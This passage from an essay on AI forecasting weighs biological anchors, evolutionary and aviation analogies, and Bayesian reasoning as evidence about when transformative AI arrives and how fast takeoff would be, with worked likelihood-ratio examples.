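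The middle of Cotra's range is about 12 orders of magnitude above the roughly 10^23 operations it took to train GPT-3. Closing that gap takes 22 years at the forecast rate of growth and 12 at the actual rate. Davidson's model gave a median of 2043, and rerunning it with the newer growth figures gives 2030.

Biology was therefore not the main source of the error, but it wouldn't have deserved much credit if the forecast had been right. At the actual growth rate, an anchor that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 shifts the forecast date by only about three years. Astral Codex Ten reports that dropping every anchor except a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

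Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, and one of his objections was to the estimate that proved wrong, Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress. He calculated that this rate implied that researchers with 2006 methods could match any deep-learning result of 2021 with about 50 times as much computing power, which he found absurd. He was less accurate about what would happen instead. He suspected that the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, and expected a different approach to replace it. By early 2026, scaling had mostly continued to work and no such replacement had appeared.

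A much simpler method may have done better than the anchors. In 2017 eight researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each drew a curve of their own expectations, according to a participant who commented on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Their median dates ran from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. This result suggests that counting the operations in a brain added little, though one small group with such a wide spread could easily have been lucky.

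Forecasts have kept moving earlier in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when AI will be so good at programming that a leading developer would rather lose its human programmers than the AI. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra checked her January predictions and found that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. By August, AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but none had organised a wedding. These newer forecasts are based on measurements of AI systems and make little use of comparisons with brains.

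Even an accurate arrival date would not determine takeoff speed. Suppose that automating AI research took 10^32 operations with today's algorithms and automating all other intellectual work took 10^36. Effective compute would cover that gap in just under four years at the recent growth rate, or much sooner if the automated researchers sped up that growth. Forecasting takeoff this way requires both thresholds and the size of the speedup, and the anchors provide none of these.

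### Human evolution as a precedent

Some people use biology to argue about takeoff itself. Yudkowsky points out that humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and diverged recently in evolutionary terms, yet only humans have built a civilisation. If small changes to a brain had such large effects, small changes to an AI system might also make its abilities jump suddenly.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replies that natural selection favours whatever helps an animal reproduce, and for most of evolutionary history that wasn't the kind of intelligence that leads to technology. When the pressures changed, these abilities improved quickly, though perhaps without a jump. Developers have wanted useful AI all along, so Christiano doesn't expect a similar shift in AI development.

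Others credit culture. Our ancestors may have become capable learners long before they could learn much from one another, and once they could, knowledge built up rapidly. If AI has similar unused ability, a jump is more likely. But language models already learn from a large share of what people have written, so AI may have had much of this gain.

Even if everyone agreed on what happened to our ancestors, the time it took would be hard to convert into a forecast for AI. It can be converted as a share of history or as a number of generations, and there is no good reason to prefer either. The human and chimpanzee lines separated roughly six million years ago, about 1% of the time since the first nervous systems. AI research is about 70 years old, so 1% of its history is about eight months. Six million years is also a few hundred thousand human generations, and at one AI generation every six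 months, that many would take more than 100,000 years.

A takeoff can also be gradual without being slow. Christiano calls a takeoff gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes over 20 years to double, so growth during a takeoff could be gradual in this sense and still be faster than at any time in history.

### Birds and planes

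Kokotajlo has defended biological comparisons by pointing to flight. In 1900 a sceptic could have listed many things engineers didn't understand about birds, such as how they soar for hours or keep their balance in gusts. Kokotajlo guessed that an engine's power-to-weight ratio mattered most, and then had an assistant collect the data. Engines matched bird muscle on this ratio at about the time of the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903.

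He concludes that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that AI will be hard to build. Evolution tends to produce complicated and efficient designs even when a simple, wasteful one would work. To argue that AI is far off, a sceptic has to name something AI needs that engineers won't work out soon.

That is a good reply to the sceptic, but as Kokotajlo says, flight is only weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. One reader offered nuclear fusion as a counterexample. The Sun shows that fusion works, and engineers have long known that they need high temperature and pressure, but there are still no commercial fusion plants. Another reader pointed out that flight evolved several times and human-level intelligence only once.

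The comparison with birds is also about when a technology arrives. The strength of bird muscle helped show when planes would get off the ground, but nobody could have used it to predict that a plane would break the sound barrier 44 years later.

### When an analogy supports a conclusion

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets probably have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun, and some of them spin and have moons. He lists many similarities, but they do little to support his conclusion, since orbiting a star and having a moon aren't enough to produce life.

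Such arguments don't meet the conditions that Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, set out for analogies in the 1960s. The features that two systems share must be the ones that produce the effect in the system we already understand (the source), and the other system (the target) must not lack anything essential to that cause. Paul Bartha later developed a similar two-part test. There must be a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the effect, and there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would break it.

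Flight does well on this test. Birds and planes both need more power to stay in the air if they are heavier, because gravity and the properties of air are the same for both. Feathers don't matter, since a wing can produce lift without them.

A mammal and a block of tightly stacked computer chips both produce heat throughout their volume and lose it mainly through their surface. Doubling every dimension of the block halves its surface per unit of volume, so with the same cooling and surface temperature, each cubic centimetre can produce only half as much heat. The analogy holds because these shared features are what limit heat production. We can therefore also tell that it will fail if engineers run coolant through channels inside the block, since heat no longer has to reach the outer surface. Once we know this much, we can calculate the limit for the chips directly, without the analogy.

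One argument holds that a larger population of AI researchers will produce less per researcher, just as a larger mammal uses less energy per gram. The analogy is doubtful because the cause of the pattern in mammals is still disputed, and two proposed causes, heat loss and blood delivery, don't limit the discovery of better algorithms.

AI also has a critical feedback loop that the biological case lacks. AI systems that discover a better algorithm can use it to run more copies of themselves, whereas a mouse doesn't get better blood vessels by burning more energy. The analogy therefore can't show how strong the feedback will be in AI.

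Human research is a better source of evidence than biology because the causes of its diminishing returns, such as duplicated work, should also affect AI researchers. Forecasters can learn something from it about how quickly problems get harder, but not whether better AI will make up for the added difficulty, so direct estimates of the returns to software research matter more.

### From an analogy to a probability

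How far should a forecaster move after learning that returns slow down in many other domains? Bayes' rule gives the answer:

new odds = old odds × P(finding, if takeoff is slow) / P(finding, if takeoff is fast)

Suppose a survey of other domains has a 90% chance of finding slowing returns if AI takeoff will be slow, and an 80% chance if it will be fast. If the survey does find slowing returns, the likelihood ratio is 1.125, and someone who gave a slow takeoff a 50% probability should raise it to 53%.

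These two probabilities are illustrative, not measured. They are close because slowing returns are common, and mammals would have the same metabolism whether AI took off slowly or quickly.

Even a gap of 0.1 is generous. For the finding to be more likely in a slow-takeoff world, something has to connect AI with the other domains. Suppose the connection is a general law that slows all such systems. If the law holds, the survey is certain to find slowing returns, and if it doesn't, the chance is 0.8. The probability of the finding in a slow-takeoff world is then 0.9 only if the law holds in half of those worlds (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9). If it holds in a tenth of them, the probability is 0.82, and the forecast moves from 50% to 50.6%. Apparent exceptions such as bacteria and the economic output of cities make such a law hard to believe.

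The choice of domains matters too. Someone who looks only for cases of slowing returns will find plenty in either world, so the ratio is 1 and the forecast shouldn't change.

The table shows how much wider the gap would have to be to make a real difference.

| P(finding), slow takeoff | P(finding), fast takeoff | Ratio | A forecast of 50% becomes | A forecast of 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
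| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 75% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 90% | 69% |

A forecaster who wants to justify one of the lower rows needs a finding that would probably have come out differently if takeoff were going to be fast. An experiment on AI research itself could provide one. Developers might hold hardware fixed and find that each improvement to their AI systems takes longer than the last, even with the improved systems doing the research. That result would be surprising if takeoff were going to be fast.

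A good track record for this kind of analogy could also widen the gap. Kokotajlo has called for a study of many inventions that have an obvious counterpart in biology. Suppose the study found that 90% of the technologies that went on to improve slowly had biological counterparts with slowing returns, compared with only 30% of those that improved quickly. If AI were similar enough to the technologies in the study, a forecaster could use 0.9 and 0.3 as the likelihoods, and finding slowing returns in AI's biological counterpart would raise the probability of slow improvement from 50% to 75%.
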